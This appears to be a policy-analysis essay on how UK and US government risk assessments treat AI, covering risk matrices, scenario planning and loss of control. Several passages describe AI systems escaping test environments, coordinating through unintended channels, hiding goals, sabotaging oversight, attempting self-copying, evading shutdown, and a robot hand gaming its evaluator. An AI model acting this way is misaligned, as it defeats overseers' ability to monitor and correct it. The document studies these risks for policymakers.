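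The government classed AI as a chronic risk. The 2023 edition mentioned it only briefly. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, the harms it named were misinformation, disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The government promised a separate process for chronic risks but had not yet completed it. In *UK risk register digest*, the reviewer for the trade publication Professional Security thought it a shame that the new edition did not update such serious risks.

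In the 2025 edition, the government again gave misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of harm AI could cause. It added that advances in AI had implications for chronic and acute risks. It also listed "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among 26 drivers of chronic risk, none of which has a likelihood or impact score.

The 2026 edition adds more technology risks, including a failure of digital resilience, two kinds of damage to data infrastructure and a cyberattack on the water supply. The government drew on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 for the digital resilience entry and on reported attacks against water companies for the water supply entry. AI remains a chronic risk, but the government now requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks such as AI make that risk worse. The department responsible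 for an entry on cyberattacks, for example, has to consider AI when it sets the score.

### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

The separate process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it and argue that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment "less effective". They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how chronic and acute risks might affect each other.

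They also give organisations a procedure for applying the results. A group picks several chronic risks and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In their example, AI-designed ransomware increases the number of cyberattacks, firms try to hire more defenders, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many of them exposed. The group follows the consequences over one year, then two to three, three to five and up to twenty years, and decides what to change. A group can find weaknesses in a plan this way without agreeing on a probability, but a minister can't use the exercise to decide whether to spend more on countering ransomware than on preparing for floods.

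AI gets four pages. The stated focus is frontier AI, and most of the harms come from misuse or ordinary use, including biased decisions, poisoned training data, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation and lost jobs. The analysts warn that openly available models could help less skilled attackers. They also list an AI arms race between countries among the longer-term uncertainties, because it would make global agreement on misuse harder to reach. A diagram links AI to two acute risks in the register, with notes that AI might help people design biological weapons and carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks.

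The chapter does not discuss loss of control. It comes closest in its opening definition, which mentions that advances in AI may outpace safety measures. The omission was not due to ignorance of the subject, because the Government Office for Science had already considered existential risk in its 2023 paper on frontier AI. The chapter cites that paper, but only for the kinds of task that AI systems can perform.

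The workshop advice may also steer people away from discussing the worst outcomes. It warns groups against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests that someone ask about the opposite side if a discussion goes to either extreme. This is sensible for a firm planning its workforce, but in a group thinking about catastrophe it would tend to cut short the most important part of the discussion. However, the same guidance recommends an opening exercise in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable.

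### Loss of control in another register

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Replying for the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was already in the Chronic Risks Analysis and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next edition would include them. That edition, published in July, had no entry for loss-of-control scenarios.

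So part of the government has considered loss of control as a risk in its own right. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios in the departmental register or say how severe they were or whether officials had assigned them probabilities. Outsiders can dispute the 2.5% fatality rate behind the pandemic entry, but his answer gives them nothing similar to challenge.

A companion question was about how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan answered for the science department in March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), citing research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and a funding programme of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their operators' goals. Narayan named no plan or committee for handling an emergency.

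Events over the summer changed the government's approach. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have. All the incidents began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The minister also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

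The government went further on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out work on how to respond to a serious incident caused by agents, which "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are used to. Ministers will also look at ways to identify and report near misses, and consider whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control. Most of these are still commitments to examine or explore options. But a working system for reporting near misses could eventually produce the kind of record for AI that the Accident Sequence Precursor programme built for reactors.

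The October measures do not include a scored entry. A Commons report on AI followed in November, but the July edition of the register was still current in early December.

### What the matrix hides

An AI entry would be useful only if the scores were informative, and the scoring system can give equally likely hazards different scores. It measures likelihood over five years for accidents and over two years for attacks. If a hazard has a 1.5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿ, which is 7.3% over five years and 3.0% over two. The hazard therefore scores 4 for likelihood if it is an accident and 3 if it is an attack. The same happens for any annual rate between about 1.0% and 2.5%, and again at the boundaries between the lower bands. A reader who compares the scores directly will underrate attacks relative to accidents, although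 the government describes the common scale as allowing "like-for-like comparison".

If a terrorist group used an AI model to attack the water supply, officials would assess the risk over two years. If an AI system did the same damage without anyone intending it, the risk would presumably count as non-malicious, and officials would assess it over five years. Two events that are equally probable in any given year could therefore be in different columns. The government could avoid this by publishing an annual rate beside each score.

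The impact scale has a larger problem at the top. The upper limits of the first four bands for deaths rise about fivefold from one band to the next, but the fifth band, which begins just above 1,000 deaths, has no upper limit. It includes the pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths. If the scale continued in fivefold steps, the pandemic would score 9 and an event that killed everyone in the country would score 11. A planner who saw only the matrix could not tell either from an accident that killed 1,100 people. In the 2026 edition the pandemic shares its square with the loss of drinking water, but a risk can also reach the top band through damage to essential services, so a reader cannot infer from the shared square that the death tolls are similar.

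This matters especially for frontier AI catastrophes, because the main disagreement is about outcomes well above 1,000 deaths. People who expect an AI disaster to resemble a bad industrial accident and people who fear human extinction could both give the risk a 5 for impact.

The lowest likelihood band, which covers everything below 0.2%, is almost as coarse. Under the entry test in the earlier classified assessment, a risk could qualify with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, or about 0.005% over five years, so two risks in that band could differ fortyfold in probability.

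In the 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different size, and it can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The register's bands allow the second error. Suppose one hazard has a 24% chance of killing 900 people and another has a 6% chance of killing 1,100. Both score 4 for likelihood, but the first scores 4 for impact and the second scores 5. The matrix therefore ranks the second hazard higher, although its expected death toll is 66 and that of the first is 216.

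Cox also found that matrices perform worst when the more likely hazards are less severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many hazards follow this pattern. Small floods and small outbreaks, for example, are far more common than large ones.

These results matter most when an organisation merges the two scores into a single rating and uses it to decide spending. The public register keeps the scores separate, and its main purpose is emergency planning. A hospital estimating how many beds a pandemic would fill can use the figure of 1.34 million patients and ignore the matrix. But the government also uses likelihood and impact to identify the country's "most significant risks", and Cox's objections apply to that use.

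Scores can also change a great deal when the hazard itself has not. The loss of drinking water moved from the lowest impact band in 2025 to the highest in 2026, because further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. The process should correct mistakes like this, but the size of the correction means that the first score for any new risk, including AI, deserves little confidence.

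### Can AI hide inside other entries?

The government currently treats AI as an amplifier of risks that already have scores. A good argument for this is that a person who uses a model to help make a biological weapon is still carrying out a biological attack, and the register has entries for those. A separate AI entry could count the same deaths twice. It could also give the planning to a department that knows about software when the emergency needed doctors and vaccines. The register treats climate change the same way, with a separate owner and score for each of its sudden harms, such as floods, heatwaves and wildfires.

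AI can greatly amplify a risk without changing its score, because the scoring bands are wide. Muncaster (2026), in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, reported that the new cyber entries have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a "moderate" impact, which corresponds to no more than 200 deaths. Suppose that without AI an attack had a 6% chance of happening and would kill 50 people, and that AI raised these figures to 24% and 190. Expected deaths would rise about fifteenfold, from 3 to 46, but neither the likelihood score nor the impact score would change. The department might record the evidence about AI in its classified assessment, but the matrix would not show the increase.

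The 2025 edition also hides individual scores because the UK government combined some of the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. If one attack in a group of four scores 5 for impact and the other three score 2, the group averages 2.75 and appears as moderate. AI could make one of those attacks potentially catastrophic without changing the group's average much.

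The amplifier approach has a more basic gap for loss of control, because the register may have no entry for AI to amplify. If an AI system spread through computer networks and resisted attempts to shut it down, the effects might resemble a cyberattack. But the register's method for assessing attacks starts with a human adversary's intent, which would be absent here. The diagram in the Chronic Risks Analysis has no line from AI to any emergency of this kind.

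### The case for a scored entry

The definitions of acute and chronic risk support an entry for loss of control in the register. Chronic risks are supposed to call for changes in policy and strategy, while acute risks may need an emergency response. The incidents of summer 2026 were discrete events that unfolded over hours or days, and the government is now paying for a team to respond to the next one, so by its own definitions it is preparing for an acute risk. The Chronic Risks Analysis avoids probabilities on the grounds that the risks are systemic and enduring. That description fits job losses and biased decisions much better than it fits a single event such as an AI system escaping from a test environment.

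A high score also has practical consequences. In its update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the UK government says that the Cabinet Office has written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out when the Cabinet Office should take over from the lead department and who would then do what. Boards for the catastrophic risks review the plans of individual sectors and can refer problems to the National Security Council. Classifying a risk as chronic does not bring it into that system or give local emergency planners and businesses, for whom the government writes the register, a scenario to rehearse.

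Earlier critics of the register made related points about extreme risks in general. The House of Lords committee, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), thought the government's assessment did not look far enough ahead and gave too little attention to unlikely but very damaging events. The Royal Academy of Engineering's review favoured exploring several scenarios for a risk instead of one. In *Future Proof* (2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, named AI and biological threats as extreme risks for which the country was poorly prepared. The longer horizon adopted in 2023 partly addresses the Lords' criticism. The other criticisms still apply to AI, because a single scenario cannot represent both a few days of disrupted services and a permanent loss of control.

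The lack of a precedent does not disqualify AI either, since the register scores a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has never led to a nuclear exchange. Officials already assess attacks by combining the attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability, and this method could be adapted for AI. The three factors are close to the propensity, capability and access that the *International AI Safety Report* treats as conditions for severe loss of control. The AI Security Institute's tests could provide evidence on each, though the resulting percentage would still be a degree of belief.

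### The case against one

A single likelihood score would conceal how far experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 0.03% and another at 6%. Over five years these become about 0.15% and 27%, which fall in the first and fifth bands. An accurate entry would need an uncertainty line across the whole width of the matrix. If officials chose the middle band instead, readers might mistake a compromise between opposing views for a measurement.

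The choice of scenario could do as much damage. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes, but experts disagree about whether human extinction is one. A cautious department might choose a week of disruption to hospitals and banks, which would be easier to defend and plan for. People could then cite the official score as evidence that the government had assessed catastrophic AI risk and found it moderate.

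The government can also argue that it doesn't need to identify every cause, because it builds general capabilities, such as stockpiles and response teams, for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. This argument is strong for handling the physical aftermath of an AI incident but weak for stopping the incident, because none of the usual capabilities can find and shut down copies of an AI system running in several countries. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in October that responding to AI agents would require new expertise.

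On balance, treating AI as an amplifier of other risks is reasonable for misuse, provided departments publish how much of each score they attribute to AI. But it leaves loss of control without a public scenario, an owner outsiders can identify or a place in the system of plans for catastrophes. An entry for loss of control with no likelihood score would provide all three and answer the objection about false precision. The register already describes a conventional attack on the UK mainland without publishing any scores for it.

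## The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030

The National Risk Register has no public scenario for loss of control, but in June 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published one. GO-Science advises ministers and has a team that studies possible futures. Its scenario is one of five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a guide for policymakers in every department. The guide updates *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which GO-Science put together quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

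Groups using the Chronic Risks Analysis write their own short scenarios, whereas GO-Science supplies finished ones. A department tests a plan by imagining carrying it out in each of the five scenarios and looking for where it would fail.

### From 32 combinations to five

In 2023 the team listed 27 things that nobody could predict about AI, from chip supply to public sentiment. With help from more than 70 experts, it grouped the 27 into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 possible futures.

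To remove the futures that make no sense, the team used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting variables that are hard to quantify. Analysts compare each outcome with every outcome of the other variables and ask whether the two could exist together. With five variables and two outcomes each, there are 40 pairs to check. If a pair is impossible, they discard every future that contains it. One impossible pair removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three variables can each take either value.

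These checks can wrongly rule out a future if the people making them don't imagine how it could come about. High use of AI can exist alongside low safety if people wrongly believe that a system is safe, as happens in the 2026 scenario with the worst loss of control. In 2023 the experts thought that high use fitted best with high safety, since people avoid systems they don't trust, so a strict analyst might have ruled out every future with high use and low safety.

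Thirteen futures passed the checks, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The final five are therefore not a sample of what is likely to happen.

For the 2026 update, GO-Science made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the earlier version had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, but it does not describe a second round of elimination. It rewrote four of the five earlier scenarios and replaced the fifth.

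### The five futures

AI progress slows after 2028 in two of the scenarios. In Slow Burn, defences contain most of the harm and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues at its recent pace and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Augmented Growth is the most favourable of the five scenarios, with people still supervising most work and allied countries sharing safety standards. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff with AI, unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit leaves the UK. In Take-Off, progress accelerates and AI outperforms human experts at almost every mental task.

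| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest outcome the team considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The scores are rough; for example, the main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, but an annex gives it a 2.

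Loss of control occurs in Open Frontier as well as in Take-Off. Operators in Open Frontier occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. AI progress has slowed in this scenario, so a department can't dismiss loss of control just because it doubts that AI will become superhuman.

### Inside Take-Off

The turning point in Take-Off comes in 2029, when AI systems have automated the research that produces their successors and each generation improves on the last more quickly. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. Close allies, including the UK, get limited access to the best systems several months late, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind, and both countries neglect safety to keep up.

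During training, the leading system acquired the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. Its developers never intended this and don't know about it. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incident looks like a one-off and the repair seems to work. The system covertly sabotages projects that might limit its autonomy, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. People have given it significant control over critical systems, and they approve recommendations they barely understand. The scenario therefore combines the capability, propensity and access that the *International AI Safety Report* treats as conditions for severe loss of control.

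The scenario ends before any catastrophe. In a short outlook to 2040, GO-Science says such a system might disrupt infrastructure, use its scientific abilities to cause harm, or manipulate powerful people, and in the most extreme case could threaten humanity's existence. GO-Science gives no figures for deaths or damage, so hospitals cannot use the scenario for planning as they can the register's pandemic entry.

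The 2023 scenario closest to Take-Off, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, was more ambiguous. Its most advanced system had passed every agreed check and scored 4 for safety, and experts could not tell whether it was dangerous. In Take-Off, the reader knows the system is dangerous. The older scenario may prepare officials better, because they are more likely to face doubt than certainty. Removing it also left the set with no scenario in which AI of the highest capability might turn out to be safe.

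### Why the stories have no probabilities

GO-Science chose not to assess how likely each scenario is. It explains that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. In its view, analysts can reduce risk by collecting data or calculating probabilities, but neither would resolve deep uncertainty.

That reason is too strong. People can state a degree of belief about an event that has never happened, as the lottery-basket comparison showed, and new data on AI capabilities should change that belief. A better reason is that the five scenarios overlap and leave gaps between them. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. The branches of an event tree exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%. Anyone who wanted to give the scenarios probabilities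 would first have to redraw them to meet those two conditions.

The scenarios still reflect judgements about likelihood. The experts in 2023 discarded futures they found implausible, which is a crude probability estimate with only two values. In its key findings for 2026, GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so GO-Science evidently considers at least that part of the scenario less likely than not.

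### Stress-testing a reporting duty

*Future of environmental monitoring* describes a small stress test, a workshop at which 21 people from the Environment Agency, the environment department and related bodies tested a policy vision against four scenarios about wireless networks. The participants first read the vision and the scenarios, then split into four groups.

Suppose ministers proposed that AI developers must report, within three days, any incident in which a system acted outside its operator's instructions. This is plausible, because the government promised in October 2026 to look at ways of reporting near misses. For each scenario, GO-Science suggests asking what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the department should change now. A completed grid might look like this.

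| Future | How the duty fares by 2030 | Change to make now |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Companies mostly report deleted emails, and critics call it red tape | Set a threshold for severity |
| Open Frontier | Users modify downloaded models, and the original developers never hear about the incidents | Extend the duty to cloud providers and businesses that run AI |
| Augmented Growth | Allies pool their reports, but some countries hold theirs back | Agree on a common form with allies |
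| Transformation Economy | Two US companies supply most users, whose staff check the AI's work less and less | Require automatic logs, and write reporting into government contracts |
| Take-Off | The leading system hides what it does, so operators have little to report | Pay for outside tests, and keep logs that the system cannot alter |

The Take-Off row is the most useful because the reporting duty could make things worse in that scenario. Few reports would arrive, and ministers might take the low count as proof of safety. The department could keep the duty but decide in advance that a low count proves nothing by itself. Tamper-proof logs are a good place to start, because logs would help in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The workshop would also be more realistic if some participants knew only what officials in the scenario would know.

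The department then needs warning signs of which future is approaching. One is the delay before a downloadable model matches the best private one, which GO-Science puts at about three months in 2026. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the delay is about 18 months, while in Open Frontier the gap in performance has narrowed significantly. The department could commit now to covering cloud providers if the delay shrinks. Another sign is how much freedom people give AI. The AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to outside services, and found that new ones in finance increasingly let the systems move money or trade rather than only read data.

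The department should also estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The companies reported half of the incidents the researchers found, which suggests that they reported about half of all incidents and that the true total is about 80. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. An AI system that hid its actions from both groups would make the estimate too low, so this sign would be least reliable in the Take-Off scenario.

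### Where the stories mislead

Officials cannot use scenarios to rank spending without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Suppose an official can fund either retraining, which would bring £500 million of benefit in Transformation Economy, or better methods for detecting deceptive AI, which would bring £10 billion in Take-Off, but not both. Ignoring the other scenarios, detection has the higher expected benefit if Take-Off is more than one-twentieth as likely as Transformation Economy. The official needs to know whether that relative likelihood is above or below one-twentieth, but doesn't need a precise probability.

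Even this calculation requires estimates of what each future would cost, which the AI scenarios lack. By contrast, GO-Science's *Net zero society* (2024) describes four scenarios and models how the UK could meet its emissions targets in each and what that might cost. A similar exercise for AI would be much harder, but even rough costs for each future would show officials which probabilities matter.

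Detail can also make a scenario seem more probable than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a specific story to be more probable than a general one that includes it, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

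The same arithmetic applies to Take-Off. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is 20%. If it arrives, suppose there is a 50% chance that it has hidden goals, and if it does, a 50% chance that people give it control of critical systems:

P(superhuman AI) = 0.20

P(superhuman AI with hidden goals and control) = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

These numbers are invented, but the second line could not be larger than the first whatever numbers were used. Five more details, such as the American partnership and the leaked memo, make the story feel real, but if each has an 80% chance given the rest, they reduce its probability to below 2%.

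The fallacy can mislead readers in either direction. They may overestimate the probability of Take-Off because it is vivid, or they may find the nationalised companies far-fetched and dismiss loss of control too. The government should care most about the broader event of people losing control of AI by any route, which is at least as probable as any single scenario that includes it.

A set of scenarios also can't reveal a danger it leaves out. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) describes three futures for Dutch national security, based on two uncertainties, how accessible advanced AI is and how widespread it becomes. The paper explicitly excludes AI that matches people across most tasks, so a Dutch official could test a plan against all three futures without considering anything like the Take-Off scenario.

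### Plans that hold up everywhere

Defenders can answer that scenarios were never meant to rank futures by likelihood. If nobody can agree on the odds, a department should look for plans that work tolerably well in every scenario. Robust decision making applies this idea with computers, testing plans against thousands of simulated futures.

This approach works well for precautions that would do little harm if they turned out to be unnecessary, such as tamper-proof logs. It works less well for choices with serious drawbacks. In 2023 GO-Science identified three "low regret" areas that would help in every scenario: reducing bias, teaching AI skills and working with other countries. Few people would object to any of them. GO-Science listed the contentious questions as trade-offs for policymakers to settle, including whether to allow open access to powerful models and how fast development should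 go.

Looking for actions that help in several scenarios can also reintroduce probabilities unnoticed. If officials favour an action because it helps in more of the five scenarios, they are in effect giving each scenario equal weight, so the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the set contains. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set had AI of the highest capability, but only one does in the 2026 set, because the team merged them. A precaution that helps only against such AI would therefore have counted twice in 2023 and once in 2026, even though the merger was not evidence that such AI had become less likely.

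### How quickly the stories aged

GO-Science consulted experts for a companion paper between April and September 2023, and the finished scenarios first became public on 28 April 2025. Each scenario included imagined "turning points" for 2025, but about a third of that year had passed by the time of publication.

The turning point in AI "Wild West", in which authoritarian states began to sell capable AI services around the world at competitive prices, was close to what happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and China has since become the leader in downloadable models. The turning point in AI Disappoints was much less accurate. In that scenario, investors fled in 2025 and caused a brief financial crisis, but in reality the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between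 2023 and 2025. The 2026 scenarios still include the crash, but it now happens in 2028.

The scenarios were not offered as forecasts, so their missed dates are a minor problem. A more serious one is that AI has already surpassed the least capable systems they described. In AI Disappoints, the most pessimistic scenario, the AI systems of 2030 struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. By 2026, GO-Science was describing existing systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields. It also cited METR's time horizons, which had grown from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. A department that still used AI Disappoints would be testing its plans against weaker AI than already exists.

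Less than three months after the new edition came out, ministers told Parliament about that summer's incidents with AI agents. These incidents were much milder than those involving the rogue systems in Open Frontier, and they happened in testing or development, but GO-Science had set that scenario in 2030. An update every three years is probably too slow, at least for the capability and security scores.

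### Did the scenarios change any decision?

GO-Science reports that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new set for its own planning. Officials assumed that AI would become advanced and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. They extended the other three further into the future, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible and what they would mean for health and care.

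This was careful work, and the decision to drop two futures shows that a department will make its own judgement of likelihood or relevance if the scenarios come without one. But the only result reported in the published account is better scenarios, and it names no policy that the department adopted, abandoned or changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the update, covers the recommended uses but also gives no example of a changed decision.

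The scenarios may have effects that are hard to see. For example, an official who has thought through the Take-Off scenario might ask better questions in a meeting that nobody records. Still, the clearest shift in British policy on loss of control in 2026 came after real incidents. With little effort, departments could produce better evidence of the scenarios' effects by writing down a plan and its budget before a stress test and publishing what they changed afterwards.

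## The US assessment that declined to give AI a probability

GO-Science could leave probabilities out of its scenarios because no law required them. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the likelihood and consequences of disasters that could set back civilisation, including those caused by emerging technologies. The researchers who did the assessment gave figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes and a very wide range for nuclear war, but called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

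### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. These thresholds are much higher than those in the UK register, whose top impact band begins just above 1,000 deaths.

Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to four of its committees within a year, and to produce a new report every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must also estimate both for the most worrying individual threats, but only where this is "reasonably feasible and credible".

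The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave the job to a research centre run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviewed unclassified studies of six hazards. It was due in December 2023, but the department published it around the end of October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). By then it was about ten months late, and its main literature search, run on 11 September 2023, was more than a year old.

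The RAND team judged catastrophes by deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but left no working governments could therefore still count as a catastrophe.

### Six hazards

The assessment's summary gives the likelihoods in the middle column below. The right-hand column converts them to likelihoods over the 30 years Congress asked about, assuming a constant yearly rate.

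| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m wide, devastating a city | Once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 m wide, devastating a country | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3,000 m wide, global devastation | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Almost zero to about 47% or more |
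| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% | Not stated |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | No figure |

The figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes come from the geological record, supplemented for asteroids by telescope observations. Nuclear war has no such record. Willis and colleagues cite the mathematician Martin Hellman, who used PRA to estimate the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that range amounts to a 9% to 60% chance.

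They also list forecasts of nuclear catastrophe and extinction, which are much lower because the events are much worse. In one forecasting exercise, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%.

Physics constrains estimates of whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction, but there is no equivalent constraint for AI. A 1976 calculation found that a nuclear explosion at ground level with a megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 1,000 square miles. It would take about 60,000 such explosions to cover all the land on Earth. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton. Analysts can therefore argue that existing arsenals are unlikely to kill everyone, even though they cannot say how likely a war is.

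Congress requested an estimate of the total risk without attaching the words "feasible and credible." The RAND team still gave no figure for it, finding overall that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

### The case against a number

In a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", Willis and colleagues give two reasons. One is that there is too little evidence. AI is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and some processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They argue that expert elicitation would not help much with hazards as new as AI, so they would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

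The team's other reason was that the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability times consequence, as analysts often do with risks, would hide more than it revealed. For every hazard, they instead asked how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. This approach separates the well-understood steps in a chain of events from the poorly understood ones and helps planners find places to intervene.

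The argument about evidence is strong for AI, but the argument about comparison is weaker because hazards that arise in different ways still compete for the same money. Willis and colleagues compare all six hazards on a chart by geographic extent and quality of evidence. The chart shows planners that unaligned artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks but does not share their goals) would have global effects and is poorly understood, but not whether it deserves more money than asteroids do.

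The team also applied its standard unevenly. It called the true probability of nuclear war unknowable, yet gave a range for it in the summary. The AI chapter mentions surveys with median estimates of 2% to 5% for very bad outcomes, but the summary gives Congress no range for AI that it could challenge.

### What "deeply uncertain" means

Willis and colleagues take their definition of deep uncertainty from earlier RAND work. Uncertainty is deep if analysts cannot answer at least one of these questions, or if the people making the decision disagree about the answer:

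- which model describes the forces that shape the future
- what probabilities to give the quantities in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

All of these apply to AI. Experts disagree about whether greater capability would lead to loss of control, how likely that is, and how much progress people should give up to avoid it.

The team also distinguishes aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but its definitions could confuse readers who know the terms. Risk analysts usually call uncertainty aleatory if it comes from chance, like the roll of a die, and epistemic if it comes from ignorance that research could reduce. Willis and colleagues use "epistemic" for things that are unknown and cannot be known, and say that research can sometimes turn such uncertainty into the aleatory kind. Under the usual definitions, much of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic, which is a reason to study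 it rather than give up on estimates.

### A judgement without a number

The AI chapter compares AI to petrol on a fire because the RAND team thinks it mostly makes other dangers worse, either through misuse or by pursuing the wrong goal in an important system. A volcano or a bomb, by contrast, does physical damage directly. In one example of an AI pursuing the wrong goal, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

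For nuclear war, the team thinks an AI system is unlikely to launch a weapon by itself. It thinks a much more likely danger is that a leader would wrongly believe an attack was under way because of a faulty warning system, or that a government would overestimate its ability to destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike. For pandemics, the team notes that AI can help design dangerous molecules but that someone still has to make them in a laboratory.

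Willis and colleagues are much more dismissive of an AI takeover, calling its likelihood over a century unknowable but finding "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. For the 30-year finding, they cite one work on whether AI could be conscious and another on whether apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from how researchers measure them. Answering either question would not settle what AI could do by the 2050s. They also find too little evidence that AI would turn other dangers into global catastrophes within those 30 years.

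The same team warns elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low. But a busy official would probably conclude from "no compelling evidence" in the AI chapter that the risk over 30 years is small. The chapter therefore implies a rough probability without stating it, so nobody can check whether it was right.

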